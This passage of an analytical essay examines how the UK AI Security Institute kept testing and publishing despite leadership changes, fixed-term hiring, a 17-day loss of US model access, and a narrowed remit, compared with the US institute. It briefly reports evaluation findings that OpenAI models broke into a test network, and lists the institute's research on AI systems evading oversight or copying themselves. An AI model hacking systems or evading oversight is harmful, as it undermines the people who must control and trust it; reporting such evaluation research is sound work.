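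Ilott's promotion made him responsible for the institute he had founded, according to the government's biography page, *Ollie Ilott*. When the government advertised for a director, Ilott, who had once done the job himself, ran the information session for applicants. De Zoete also knew what the founders had intended, although he had been outside the institute's management since then.

Burnikell comes closest to the career official whom supporters of long service have in mind. He joined the civil service through an internship and its graduate scheme, and has worked at the institute under all three prime ministers. According to *Nate Burnikell*, he has held several leadership posts there, most recently running its research and evaluation teams.

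This kind of continuity preserves the reasons for the institute's practices better than the knowledge of how to carry them out. Neither Ilott nor de Zoete came to the institute as a tester, and Irving's exit is a bigger scientific loss. In *Reflections on AISI* he gives family reasons for leaving and says he will start a nonprofit in California. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* notice, also from June 2026, advertised for a scientific leader equal in rank to the director. UKTN's August report on the new leadership names de Zoete and Burnikell but no research chief. In November the institute described those two as its directors when they wrote to the prime minister, so the research post may still have been vacant.

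### A young and growing staff

UKTN (2024) reported that the institute had 24 researchers in February 2024 and hoped to triple that number by the end of the year. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to the AI Security Institute's notice for the director's post. Even if none of the original 24 had left, they would have made up less than a quarter of the technical staff. With steady hiring and no departures, the average technical employee would have been there for about a year and a half, and any departures would shorten that.

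The published totals don't include a leaving rate, so they don't show how many of the early testers remain. They do show that most of the staff hadn't been there long, so a mostly long-serving staff can't be why the UK institute kept testing and publishing. Growth may have helped, because each early researcher had roughly three newcomers to teach, spread over more than two years, which is much easier than replacing a whole team at once.

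Many of the newcomers are also on fixed-term appointments. British departments normally have to fill posts through open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that in 2024 the regulator began letting the institute appoint a few specialists for fixed periods without a competition, because AI researchers expect to go from application to first day in about a week.

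The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), the official list of the best-paid appointments of this kind, has 15 entries for the institute between April and October 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended). All 15 are temporary 24-month appointments and none is a secondment, unlike every other appointment on the list. These appointments are only a sample of the institute's staff, but they suggest that it mostly hires people directly instead of borrowing them from AI companies.

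### Jade Leung's two jobs

From August 2025 to September 2026, Leung was both the institute's technology chief and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She divided her time between the two roles and reported directly to the prime minister and the science secretary, according to Markson.

The arrangement let test results reach Downing Street without first passing through several layers of officials, and it let the institute know what the prime minister was worried about. The US institute, by contrast, seems to have had little influence on its government's decisions about models in 2026. Leung's access may also have helped the UK institute's position in the 2026 reorganisation, though a new prime minister alarmed by AI could have brought the institute closer to Downing Street anyway.

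Leung's two jobs could conflict, because an adviser on AI has to attract investment as well as prevent harm. When she stepped down, Narayan praised her for building the institute, establishing AI Growth Zones and securing an AI deal with Ukraine, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Someone who is asking AI companies to build data centres in Britain has a reason not to embarrass them. A tester could reasonably have wondered which job Leung put first, though nothing suggests that she softened a finding.

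The institute's link to the prime minister through Leung ended when she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She still advises the government's new AI Taskforce on security and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The next prime ministerial adviser may have no connection with the institute.

### Testing, and 17 days without new models

In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had judged too dangerous to release. The Star reports that the institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

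Five months later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until US agencies had reviewed them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) gives the reason as "because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the administration also wanted to make sure the systems were secure before anyone shared them with partners. Anthropic then restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

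The White House reversed its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts 17 days without access and concludes that the institute can no longer take access for granted.

Throughout those 17 days the institute had its staff, its budget, a permanent director and a supportive prime minister. These could not stop the interruption, because the institute has no legal power to demand a model and the companies have to get along with the US government. A fixed term for de Zoete wouldn't have helped either. An Act of Parliament requiring companies to submit models before selling them in Britain might help, although companies could respond by releasing their models in Britain later.

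The December report shows that serious testing has continued since then. Both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute also disclosed that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Both models were already public by then, so the report doesn't prove that the institute again sees every model before release.

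Cooperation with the United States had looked secure a year earlier. In September 2025 the two governments promised to deepen the partnership between their institutes and to exchange staff, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The White House's request shows how little such a promise binds the administration that oversees the US institute. Cooperation with other countries depends less on Washington. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten of them have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and that several national institutes use the UK institute's Inspect software.

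### Publishing, and pressure from above

The AI Security Institute publishes on Chinese models as well as American ones. It estimates that two recent Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, have about the same hacking ability as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The institute has also published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people.

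The institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Star. Some of this secrecy is sensible, but without a list of the models the institute has tested, outsiders can't tell whether the share of research it publishes has fallen since 2023.

The institute's freedom from political direction is even harder to judge. The move to the Cabinet Office has probably made it less secure, because that department now also leads the effort to get civil servants to use AI. If the institute found that attackers could easily hijack an AI assistant the Cabinet Office had just bought for half a million officials, publishing the finding would embarrass the institute's own minister. The December report is weak evidence of how the institute would handle such a finding, because reporting that OpenAI's models are good at hacking embarrasses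 nobody in the British government.

The AI Security Institute also openly seeks ministers' support. Its notice for one strategy post asked for someone to help ensure that it had "the political backing to do its most important work". A body without legal protection needs that backing, and needing it gives staff a reason to think about a minister's reaction before they write. In one case, though, closeness to the prime minister led to publication. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote directly to Burnham on 29 November, and Downing Street published the institute's letter the next day.

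Companies are the other source of pressure. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, responded to the 2025 renaming by warning that safety testing must be "insulated from industry partnerships". The UK institute has since expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind. It depends on such relationships for access, but so far they haven't stopped it from reporting major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Google's Gemini.

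### A narrower range of risks

The clearest change to a commitment came in February 2025, when ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. They also removed its focus on bias, copyright and freedom of speech, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). The removal angered the fact-checking charity Full Fact and disappointed the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse instead.

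Hogarth disputed that much had changed. "The institute's focus from the start has been on security," UKAuthority quoted him as saying. A fair amount of evidence supports him. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page still listed research on alignment, on controlling AI systems that misbehave, and on whether AI systems could copy themselves or evade oversight. Those are the dangers that many people mean by "AI safety", and they don't appear in the US institute's official focus areas. The UK institute also kept studying how AI could influence people's views and how society could become more resilient. Eight months after the renaming, it hired an engineer to work on "societal impacts".

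The institute's remit narrowed in one area, but its core work continued. Ministers had publicly announced that it would stop looking at certain harms, which was a reduced commitment even if those harms should have been handled elsewhere.

When a minister changed the range of risks the institute covered, Ilott was director, Hogarth was chair, Irving and Leung were in their posts, and the institute was growing quickly. Nobody had to leave, and there was no shortage of money. The founders carried out the change, and at least one of them defended it. Eighteen months later, most of those people had left their original jobs, but the list of risks was still much the same. In Britain, at least, the minister's decision did more to change the range of risks than the departure of any director or scientist.

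### Why the two institutes ended up in different places

Both institutes have kept testing, but only the British one still publishes its findings. Legal protection and the number of departures can't explain this difference, because neither director is legally protected and each institute has lost two directors who clearly took office.

Many other things could explain the UK institute's continuity. It has far more staff and money than the American institute and, unlike it, has never gone a year without a named director. Several of its founders stayed close to the institute after changing jobs. Most importantly, no British government has taken office wanting to undo its predecessor's work on AI. Labour inherited the institute from the Conservatives in 2024 and kept it growing, and Burnham moved it closer to his own office. No minister is known to have ordered British testers to stop publishing,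 so it is unclear how they would respond to such an order.

The UK institute's continuity probably depended more on what the people at the centre of government wanted than on how closely the institute worked with them. The US institute's officials have also moved closer to the White House, but its public reports have not resumed.

The two countries also differ in ways unrelated to staffing. Most of the leading models are American, so a harsh report hurts a domestic company in the United States and a foreign one in Britain. And in 2026 the US government was deciding which models could go on sale, which gave it a reason to withhold evidence during a dispute. British ministers had no such decision to make. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the UK institute's reports on Gemini partly test whether the first difference matters. If they are as frank and as frequent as its reports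 on OpenAI's models, national loyalty probably has little effect on its reporting.

Comparing two institutes can't separate these explanations, because nearly all of them favour the same institute. The better-funded institute is also larger, has a friendlier government and works on less awkward subject matter.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

The 15 temporary appointments will all end between April and October 2027 if they run from the dates on the Civil Service Commission's list, which may allow a useful test. If ten of the 15 people left while the budget, the ministers and the companies' cooperation stayed the same, a retest like the one suggested for the US institute, along with a count of new reports, would show how much the work depends on those individuals. This test would not be possible if the government extended most of the appointments, although that would show that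 ministers value experienced staff.

This wouldn't show whether staff can protect a commitment from a government that dislikes it. Testing that would require a British government that kept the institute's funding and staff but wanted to stop its reports, and the next general election isn't due until 2029. The opposite case could arise sooner in the United States, if the White House allowed publication again without adding staff or money.

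Other countries could supply more cases. If the dozen or so countries with national institutes each change government about once every five years, researchers would have around twelve changes to study by the end of 2031. They would need to record each institute's resources before the change, including its number of experienced testers, because some governments will cut funding but keep the staff, and others will do the reverse.
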